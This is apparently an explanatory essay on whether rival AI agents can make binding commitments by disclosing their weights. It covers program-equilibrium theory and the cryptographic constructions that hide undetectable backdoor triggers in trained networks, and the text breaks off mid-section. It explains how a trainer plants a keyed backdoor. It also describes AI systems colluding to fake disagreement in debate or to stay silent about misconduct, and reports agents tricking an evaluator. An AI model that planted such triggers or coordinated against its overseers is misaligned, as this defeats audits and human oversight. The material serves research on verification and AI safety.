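# Binding commitments between rival AI agents that disclose their weights, when hidden backdoors cannot be ruled out

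## Commitments, disclosed weights and hidden triggers

A commitment is binding when the party that made it cannot break it or cannot gain by breaking it. People bind themselves with contracts and deposits, and rely mostly on courts to enforce them. AI agents, software systems that choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf, may have another way to bind themselves. An agent's behaviour comes from a file of weights, and its owner can give a rival a copy to study before the rival decides how to act. If the rival can tell from the file that the agent will cooperate with anyone who cooperates with it, the rival has better evidence than a promise.

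DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, ask how far this idea could help self-interested agents avoid outcomes, such as war, that leave everyone worse off. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worry that AI systems assigned to check one another could use the same means to collude. Both concerns assume that a rival can learn what an agent will do from its weights. Cryptographers have given reasons to doubt this for at least some trained networks.

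### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each run an AI agent that controls their operations on computer networks. They have drafted a treaty under which each agent leaves the other side's machines alone. An agent can keep the treaty (cooperate) or break it (defect). Each cell in the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
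| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation are usually credited with discovering it. In 1950 they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the reasoning. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

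Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Taking turns to exploit each other would give each player an average of 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Promising to cooperate beforehand doesn't help, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Moving one after the other doesn't help either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow, so the other, foreseeing this, doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. Repeated dealings can support cooperation, since a player can punish today's breach tomorrow, but the argument for defecting returns if both sides know which round is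 the last. The same argument applies to a treaty breach that settles the contest for good, because there is no later round in which to punish it.

The philosopher David Gauthier called players transparent if others could see their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention once ignoring it pays better, since even a sincere intention can change. The entry finds a more convincing use for transparency in the work of Peter Danielson, who treated the player as a computer program with a fixed rule for choosing. A rival who reads the program learns the rule, which the player can't later change.

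### Games between programs

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave this idea its standard form. It builds on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions for a machine to carry out and a file that other programs can read.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of picking "cooperate" or "defect" directly. Each program reads the other and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the choices are programs, so neither player gains by submitting a different one. If U₁(p, q) is player 1's payoff when player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the condition for player 1 is that U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every other program p′ it could have submitted. Player 2 faces the matching condition.

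The change matters because a program can contain a conditional commitment, a binding rule of the form "I cooperate if I can establish that you will". If B submits a program with that rule, A gets 3 by submitting a program that will cooperate with B's. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets 1 at most. A can no longer get 5, because that would require B to cooperate with a defector. Cooperation is now in A's interest, even though neither agent's preferences have changed. The simplest program that achieves this cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

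Mutual defection remains possible, however, because a pair of programs that ignore their input and always defect is also a program equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. Rational players who can read each other's programs can therefore cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so.

These commitments resemble legal contracts. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on commitments of this kind, describes legal contracts as devices in which each party's commitment to honour the contract depends on the other party's. But a contract needs a court to enforce it, and two hostile states may have no court that both would obey. In Tennenholtz's model, a computer that runs both programs takes the court's place.

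The model therefore assumes that the program a player submits is the one that chooses its action, and that B's program correctly predicts what A's will do. If B's program can wrongly conclude that A's will cooperate, A could again get the 5, and B risks the 0. DiGiovanni and Clifton treated this degree of mutual transparency as an upper limit on what advanced agents might achieve, and wrote in 2023 that it was not available to current systems.

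### Why weights are harder to read than source code

Duclaux and colleagues list model weights among the things that could serve as a program, along with software code, company bylaws and constitutions. This is acceptable as a definition, but in practice it covers two very different kinds of file.

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function, and the last layer produces the output. The multipliers and some added constants are the weights. Large models have billions of them, and nobody chooses them by hand. A training procedure starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs on the training examples are good enough.

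When A discloses its weights, it gives B all of these numbers. B can run the network on any message and see exactly how it responds, but B can't tell by looking at the numbers how the network would respond to messages B hasn't tried. B can't try them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of a hundred words.

Suppose a program contains the line "if the other program will keep the treaty, keep it; otherwise, break it". A reader can see that its two branches cover every case, and can reason about how the program will respond to messages nobody has written yet. A network trained to follow the same policy contains no such line. It may follow the policy faithfully, but the evidence is limited to its behavior on tested messages and whatever an analyst can learn from its weights.

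The difference between source code and trained weights is one of degree. Programmers can write code that is deliberately unreadable, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do on every input. But a player who wants others to trust its code can choose to write it plainly, as Tennenholtz did by using a small language without loops, in which every program halts. The owner of a trained network has no comparable choice after training. *Proof of Collusion*, an informal essay about how AI systems might come to trust one another, describes current systems as largely black boxes but says it is plausible that future ones could reliably verify properties of their own weights.

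An audit here means any examination of disclosed weights, by reading, testing or analysis, that is meant to predict how the agent will act. Auditing a network is hard even when its owner is honest, and harder when the owner wants the audit to fail.

### Backdoor, trigger and key

Suppose B receives the weights of A's agent and tests them for months, and the agent honours the treaty every time. But A's engineers have arranged the weights so that the agent breaks the treaty when a message carries a certain pattern in what looks like meaningless detail. Only they can produce the pattern. When they put it in a routine message, A's agent attacks. B's agent, which has concluded that A's would cooperate, does nothing, so A gets 5 and B gets 0.

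The planted feature is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is called a trigger. A trigger may be a whole input or just a small change to one. A's engineers need a secret, called the key, to produce triggers. One key can produce a great many triggers, a different one for each message, so B would gain little by blocking a pattern it had seen once.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formalizes a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a network and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the network's answer flips. For example, a bank might pay an outside company to train a network that approves loans. The company could keep the key and sell applicants a small change to the last digits of the amount they request that guarantees approval. The networks in the paper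 are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so its theorems don't automatically apply to an agent that breaks a treaty.

The bank's natural check is to test the network on applications it has held back. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, this measures accuracy well but reveals almost nothing about how the network handles rare inputs. B has the same problem. Suppose the trigger is one particular 128-bit string. If B tried a billion random strings every second for a century, its chance of finding the trigger would be about one in 10²⁰.

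Nearly every trained network misbehaves on some odd input, and many researchers have studied how to find such inputs. A backdoor differs in that it gives one party an advantage over everyone else. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure that advantage as a ratio between the troublesome inputs that the holder of the backdoor's key can produce and the best that anyone without the key can find in a reasonable time. If the ratio is 1 or below, the key gives its holder no advantage.

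### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

"Undetectable" can mean several things, depending on what the auditor gets to see and how much computing it can do.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody can detect it by querying the model (sending inputs and observing outputs). It is white-box undetectable if even someone with all the weights cannot detect it. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, since anyone with the weights can also run queries. It is also the one that matters for A and B, because disclosure gives B the weights, and B might easily find a backdoor there that queries could not detect.

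A white-box undetectable backdoor must leave the weights looking as they would after honest training. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a small network with such a backdoor and stress that no step in its calculation checks for the trigger. An auditor looking for a suspicious branch would therefore find none.

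A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. Such guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, much as the security of encrypted messages does. Someone who found a fast way to solve these problems, or who had unlimited time, might uncover the backdoor.

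A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the distributions of clean and backdoored models are so similar that even unlimited computation barely helps to tell them apart. The total variation distance ε measures how far apart the distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If an auditor receives one model that is equally likely to be clean or backdoored, the auditor's probability of guessing correctly is at most ½ + ε/2, however long it computes. For ε = 0.1, that is 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

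In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, even an auditor with unlimited computation, who could search every possible input, could not tell whether a network has a backdoor. The search would find troublesome inputs, but clean networks contain the same kind, and a dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in already knowing where some of them are.

Their result has limits that matter for the treaty. The distance between clean and backdoored models is small but not zero. The proof covers only networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The backdoor also makes the network process very different inputs almost identically, which falls short of making an agent do whatever the key holder wants.

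### The question, and five answers

Can A give B good enough reason to cooperate by disclosing its agent's weights, if B cannot rule out that A has kept a key to a hidden backdoor? *Proof of Collusion* raises the same difficulty for AI systems that rewrite their own code to look trustworthy and could plant a backdoor while doing so.

Open-source game theory studies games between agents that can read each other's code. One position, drawn from this field, is that disclosure is enough, because an agent that can establish what its rival will do can safely make its own cooperation depend on it. The opposing position is that disclosure is not enough, because weights trained by a rival may contain hidden triggers, so inspecting them can never establish what the rival will do. Some propose that the two sides build a successor together, each watching the other, and give it control of the decision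 or the resources at stake. Others propose that each side retrain the other's agent, in the hope of destroying backdoors that it cannot find. The remaining proposal is to leave any backdoor in place and limit, from outside the agent, which of its actions can take effect.

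## The case that reading each other's code makes cooperation binding

The case for disclosure rests on short programs whose behaviour theorists have worked out exactly. When A and B both submit one of these programs, the pair is a program equilibrium in which both agents keep the treaty. The programs differ mostly in the information they need about an opponent before they cooperate, which matters a great deal when the opponent is a network with billions of weights.

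### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest program compares its own text with the other program's and cooperates only if the two are identical. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits the idea to R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988), and notes that Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later used it.

This program needs the complete text of its opponent's code and its own, but it doesn't have to analyze what either does. The machine can supply the program's own text, or the programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own code.

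The weakness of cooperating only with identical code is that a difference as trivial as a renamed variable leads to defection. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine someone from another community writing a slightly different version of the same program. The two versions would defect against each other, even though the people who wrote them had the same intention.

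The problem is worse for trained networks. Two rivals who train their agents separately will never end up with identical files, so they would have to adopt a single network. Whoever trains that network could keep a key to a backdoor in it. Both copies would pass the copy check, and the other side would still be exposed to the backdoor.

### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. A proof here is a string of symbols in which every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms of arithmetic, so a computer can check it. Logicians can translate statements about programs into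 statements about numbers, so these proofs can be about code in any programming language.

Two DupocBots cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This isn't obvious, because each proof seems to require the other first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

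The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The notation □P means "P has a proof". The theorem is that if a system of axioms proves □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true"), then it also proves P. Even a reliable system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements it can prove anyway.

Let P be "both DupocBots cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, making P true. This follows from the code alone, so the axioms prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, they also prove P, so each program finds that proof and cooperates.

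Critch and colleagues begin their argument with a sentence, Ψ, constructed to mean "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". A standard theorem guarantees that such self-referring sentences exist.

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof step by step gives a second proof, of the fact that Ψ has one. Put this fact together with Ψ itself and the result is a proof that both programs cooperate.
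2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both cooperate, because their code tells them to.
3. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly what Ψ means, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

The argument is finite because the self-referring sentence avoids the endless chain in which A must prove that B proves that A proves, and so on. People who expect defection usually imagine that this chain is necessary.

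DupocBot needs a limit on its proof search to be a real program. No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof, so an unlimited search might never stop. In 2019 Andrew Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. If the axioms prove that, for all k above some threshold, a proof of P within the limit would make P true, then P has a proof for all sufficiently large k. This holds even if the hypothesis covers only much shorter proofs, as long as their permitted length grows faster than the logarithm of k. Two DupocBots with a large enough k therefore cooperate.

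The limit on proof length matters when it is small. A program limited to ten characters can't prove even that an opponent that always defects will defect, but a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is easily enough.

DupocBot also can't be exploited. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, B will cooperate whenever DupocBot finds a proof that B will. A player facing DupocBot therefore does best by cooperating in a way that the program can verify.

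DupocBot cooperates only if it can find a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The opponent's wording, programming language and goals don't matter. If the opponent would cooperate but its code is too tangled for DupocBot to find such a proof, DupocBot defects. Critch and colleagues count this proof requirement as a merit, because it rewards agents for being easy to verify. It is also the main obstacle to using DupocBot with disclosed weights because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

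Searching for proofs can be very slow too, since the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An agent that wanted its rival's trust could hand over the proof along with its code, and the rival would only have to check it.

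The result also doesn't require certainty about what the opponent will do. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. It still needs a proof, but only of a probability. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. Another variant, CIMCIC, only has to prove that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. It cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot.

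### Where the burden of proof lies

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot gives a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues call it CupodBot. Löb's theorem applies to CupodBot too, and two CupodBots prove that they will both defect, so both defect. This happens even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot because it cooperates by default.

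Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but they left the question open. The programs' proof system doesn't necessarily treat the two actions alike, so the fact that the programs are mirror images doesn't prove that they take opposite actions.

Duclaux and colleagues specified a proof system in which DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates, for every proof limit k. The system's axioms assign the numbers 0 and 1 to the two actions without fixing which action gets which number, so swapping the actions in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot will defect. If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, contradicting both proofs. Both searches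 therefore fail, and each program takes its default action, which is to defect for DupocBot and to cooperate for CupodBot.

The table gives the results in the payoffs of the treaty game, for large k. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| A's program | B always cooperates | B always defects | B runs DupocBot | B runs CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
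| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

A can get at most 3 if B runs DupocBot, but can get 5 if B runs CupodBot. B should therefore cooperate only when it has positive evidence that A will cooperate. If B audits A's weights, finds no sign of a backdoor and cooperates for that reason, it is following CupodBot's rule, but the guarantees that make the case for disclosure attractive apply to DupocBot. Critch and colleagues similarly conclude that a human institution about to reveal its inner workings should first adopt policies that resemble DupocBot's.

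Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues also wrote theirs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this doesn't weaken the theorems, because a small trusted checker verifies the models' output. Readers still have to trust the ten definitions the researchers added and the existing logic library they built on.

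The formal work also found pairs of very small programs for which nobody knows whether both cooperate, even though every line of code is public. One such pair is DupocBot and a program that cooperates with everybody except CupodBot. That program does cooperate with DupocBot, but only after searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and finding none. To prove this, DupocBot needs a short proof that the other program's search fails. Whether one exists depends on an unsolved problem about how long a system's proofs of its own consistency must be.

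Duclaux and colleagues then asked which programs players would choose from a library of eight. When players have full access to each other's code (they also model partial access), the equilibria fall into three groups. Everybody cooperates in the first group and everybody defects in the second. The third is a single symmetric equilibrium in which both players cooperate 11 times out of 18. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, where each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9.

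They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Every sampled population ended in full cooperation, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption about the unsolved cases. These results partly answer the worry that players might be stuck with the equilibrium where everybody defects, though they come from a handful of programs that the authors selected. In a larger library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

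### Cooperating by simulation

The ε-grounded Fair Bot, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, doesn't need proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose both sides submit this program. Each run cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise runs the other side's program and copies its action. The probability of more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.1, the average is ten runs, and the chance of more than a hundred is about 3 in 100,000. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it called, so both agents cooperate every time.

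Now suppose A submits a program that always defects. B's program cooperates with probability ε, which gives A 5. Otherwise it runs A's program, sees it defect, and defects too, which gives A 1. On average A gets

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

If ε is below one half, A gets less by defecting than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With ε = 0.1, for example, A gets 1.4 by defecting.

A subtler program could defect occasionally, at random. Defecting in the real game usually gains it 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Defecting inside B's simulation usually loses it 3, because B's program then defects and the subtler program gets 0 instead of 3. B's program runs the simulation with probability 1 − ε, so occasional defection is worthwhile on average if 2 is more than 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε is above one third. A and B should therefore keep ε at one third or lower. The limit in Oesterheld's theorem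 is two thirds, because defecting against a cooperator yields only 4 in the game he analyses.

This program only has to run its opponent against itself and observe the action, which requires no analysis of how the opponent works. Cooper and colleagues recommend simulation for this reason when the opponent is hard to interpret. Disclosing the weights makes simulation possible, since anyone who has them can run the network. For trained agents, this is probably the best argument that disclosure is enough.

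But the simulated opponent must behave as the real one would. A program that could tell when it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton, who build on Oesterheld's program, hide from each run how many simulations deep it is. Hiding the depth can work in a program game because the programs have few other inputs. An agent that exchanges messages with the outside world has many more, and B would have to simulate it on the messages it will actually receive.

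Oesterheld shows that DupocBot and the ε-grounded Fair Bot also cooperate with each other, although DupocBot relies on proof and the Fair Bot on simulation. If there is a proof that the Fair Bot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. The Fair Bot then cooperates too, since it either cooperates at once or copies DupocBot. A proof that the Fair Bot cooperates would therefore guarantee that it does, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

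CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot and the Fair Bot. So does PrudentBot, a stricter relative of DupocBot that refuses to cooperate with programs that cooperate unconditionally, provided that it tolerates the Fair Bot's small chance of cooperating with a defector. Any pair of these four programs cooperates and is a program equilibrium. The copy check defects against all four, and they defect against it. Rivals who design their agents separately therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance, as long as each chooses one of the four.

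### Which bargains become possible

Programs can also support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff players can reach in equilibrium. A set of payoffs is reachable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Feasible means that some combination of independent strategies produces it. Individually rational means that each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff.

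In the treaty game the minimax payoff is 1, since B can always defect and A's best reply is to defect too. A payoff of 3 each is therefore reachable. Now suppose A always keeps the treaty while B breaks it half the time. A gets 1.5 on average and B gets 4. Both payoffs are above 1, so programs can also make this lopsided deal binding by punishing any departure from it. The theorem doesn't predict which deal the players will reach.

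Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare texts, so the agreements it constructs are as fragile as the copy check. Cooper and colleagues asked how many of these agreements can be supported by more robust programs that simulate their opponents. With more than two players, Oesterheld's original program may never finish running. If each run simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one when ε is below one half.

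In their solution, each program first draws a random number, which serves as its round in an imaginary repeated game. It then runs the other programs with random inputs that place them in earlier rounds. A program in the first round simulates no others, so the process ends with probability 1. But unless the programs store and reuse earlier results, their expected running time is infinite for small ε.

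If all the programs can read the same source of random numbers, they can support every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its minimax payoff. If each program draws its own random numbers, they can't sustain some of these agreements. In one example, three pirates with 30 gold pieces would get 10 each by cooperating, but simulating programs can't sustain this split. A pirate can choose to defect only when its random draw puts it in a late round. The others notice only if their own draws put them in an even later round, so they miss too many defections for punishment to work. This limit doesn't affect A and B's treaty, because Oesterheld's original program is enough for it.

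### When the players have secrets

The results so far assume that each player knows what the other stands to gain and lose, but rivals usually don't know this. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries disputing territory. Country 1 offers a division of the land without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. So country 2 keeps them out, and the war happens although both sides would have preferred a settlement.

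DiGiovanni and Clifton address this problem by adding conditional disclosure, since neither a promise to cooperate nor the ability to reveal everything is enough. In their model, each player has a commitment device, which plays the role of a program. The device reveals the player's private information only to players whose devices are committed to revealing theirs and to carrying out the agreement. A player with any other device learns none of this information and is punished.

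DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games in which players can verifiably disclose private information. Players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect if the others shared their private information with one another and punished that player. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered only agreements under which no player would gain by lying about its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this restriction because disclosure in their model is verifiable.

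They also turn the devices into programs by extending Oesterheld's method. The programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, so a cheat can expect to gain a little, at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. With u = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.10. To cooperate, the programs must know what the others disclose and do, and they need a shared random signal to stop together.

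Reading an agent's code may reveal its secrets before anyone has committed to anything. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where they can inspect each other and send out only what their commitments allow. If a copy tries to send more, the environment deletes its contents. They are less confident about neural networks, whose commitments may be implicit in the weights. Agents trained independently by different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

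### Will advanced AIs coordinate cheaply?

Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, thinks it likely that AIs will coordinate much more easily than humans can, for example by merging into a single agent. He offers this as a judgment and asks readers whether they agree. From it he concludes that AIs won't need human law to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on AIs preserving that law for their own reasons. He also concludes that any method for making an AI safe must leave it able to coordinate with other AIs, or that AI will lose out to those that can.

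*Proof of Collusion* argues that agents can cooperate through Löb's theorem as long as their code is trustworthy and readable and each can access the other's, even if they share no design or goals. An agent whose code isn't readable could rewrite itself so that it is. Each agent would analyse its own network and produce a proof that it will keep its commitment. The proof might be enormous, but cryptographic methods could let a rival check it by reading a few random bits, or even confirm the result without learning anything else about the agent. The essay describes its arguments as not watertight, and the scheme depends on agents being able to prove properties of neural networks, which nobody can yet do at this scale.

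Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, accepts that advanced AIs might be far better than people at making credible commitments, perhaps by letting rivals inspect copies of them. But he gives three reasons why they might still fight. First, if building a more transparent agent is slow, its developer may fall dangerously far behind. Second, early AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine a rival's workings or design a trustworthy successor. Third, some agents may be so complex that the only way to learn what they would do is to run resource-intensive simulations of them, in which case even a willing agent might be unable to show its rival what it would do.

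Clifton also describes a problem that perfect transparency wouldn't solve. Agents may have to commit before they know what their rivals have committed to. In the treaty game, A might submit a program that accepts only the deal worth 4 to A, while B submits one that accepts only the deal worth 4 to B. Each program then punishes the other side, and both sides get 1. Clifton suggests adding fallback commitments, so that agents with incompatible first demands move to another round of bargaining. He also warns that small improvements in credibility could make things worse, because an agent that can commit to a treaty can also commit to carrying out a threat.

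### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperation in the examples above is good for A and B, but it may not be good for anyone else. In debate, one plan for controlling powerful AI systems, two systems point out flaws in each other's arguments so that a human judge can tell which is right. *Proof of Collusion* warns that the debaters could verify each other's commitment to a joint strategy and convincingly fake disagreement, even if their developers had trained them to have quite different goals.

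Duclaux and colleagues frame the same worry as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each of two AI systems would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would rather that neither reported, then staying silent is mutual cooperation. Any technique that helps A and B keep a treaty would also help these systems stay silent. Duclaux and colleagues also mention the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents of 2026, in which, according to reports, AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. They present this behavior as a puzzle for game theory. The incidents show that agents may collaborate, but they aren't evidence that the agents did so by proving things about each other's code.

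According to a reply published with *Proof of Collusion*, verified collusion is unlikely to arrive in time to matter, because formally verifying neural networks will probably be extremely hard. If such verification did become possible at scale, people could use the same tools to check the systems, and making AI safe would be much easier.

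## The case that a backdoor can be hidden from anyone who holds the weights

The arguments for disclosure work only if B can learn from A's weights how A's agent will respond to messages that B hasn't tried. For several kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can prevent this. Most of their proofs show that anyone who could tell a dishonestly made network from an honestly made one could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proofs cover every model if the auditor can only send it queries, but far fewer models if the auditor holds the weights.

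### A backdoor in any model

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a trainer could add a backdoor to any existing classifier using digital signatures. The owner of a private key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but can't forge them. The altered model checks whether the fine detail of its input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the signer wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

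Anyone without the private key who found an input on which the two models disagree would have forged a signature, so an auditor limited to queries can't find even one such input. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography relies on this assumption.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. If B recorded an attack on its systems, B would have evidence of a backdoor but couldn't trigger it with a different message.

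Disclosing the weights may defeat this construction, because the weights must contain the signature check. B couldn't trigger the backdoor even after finding the check, since the weights contain the public key but not the private one. But a signature check inside a treaty agent would be reason enough to reject the agent, provided that B could recognize one among billions of numbers.

### Hiding the secret in random numbers

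Training normally uses random numbers. The white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues change only how the trainer draws these numbers, not the training data or the training algorithm.

One construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network multiplies its input x by a matrix G of random numbers, adds random offsets b, and takes the cosine of each result. It then computes a weighted sum of the cosines, and the sign of the sum is its answer:

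h(x) = sign(w · cos(2π(Gx + b))).

Training adjusts only the weights w. An honest trainer draws the entries of G independently from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector k and draws G so that multiplying any of its rows by k gives a number very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, plus whole turns that make no difference. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the weighted sum, which flips the answer.

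The rows of G fall into evenly spaced bands along the direction of k, so researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". At right angles to k, the rows look like ordinary random numbers. B doesn't know which direction to examine, and there are far too many to try. Detecting the bands is called the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers trust the difficulty of these problems enough to base new encryption standards on them. The backdoor stays undetectable even if A hands over the training data and the random numbers along with the weights.

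Goldwasser and colleagues also backdoor networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. They choose random weights that vary slightly more than normal along one secret direction, which involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting this extra variation is a version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). That problem is hard if, as conjectured, no efficient algorithm can detect a small group of mutually connected points planted in a large random network of connections.

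These constructions are also an obstacle to certifying that a network is robust, meaning that no small change to an input can fool it. Suppose a training method produces robust networks. If that method has an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce a network that looks like the robust ones but can be fooled by a small change to any input. No efficient inspection of the finished network could then certify that it is robust.

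### Building the Fourier-feature backdoor

Collins and colleagues built the Fourier-feature backdoor in September 2026 with two ordinary Python libraries. Their main network had 64 inputs and 1,200 random features, and the secret involved 10 of the inputs. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of test cases correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean network. Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of its answers. The key sometimes failed because the researchers' code made the bands too wide, and narrowing them raised the flip rate to 99.8% or more.

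Six statistical tests, three on the random matrix and three on the network's behaviour, found no significant difference between the backdoored network and a clean one. But the tests also found no difference between two clean networks, so these results don't show that the tests could have caught a backdoor. The theory guarantees security only as networks grow, and Collins and colleagues warn that their results don't show that networks as small as theirs are secure. They didn't test an auditor who adapts each query to the previous answers.

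The experiment does establish that planting this backdoor takes no specialized cryptographic software. It also points to a practical weakness, which is that the trigger is always the same vector k. Anyone who obtains the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key. Collins and colleagues note that repeated use of k might show up in stored logs. A could therefore exploit this backdoor more safely in a single decisive attack than in a long series of small ones.

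### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks produced by any training method, provided that every developer, honest or not, obfuscates its network before releasing it.

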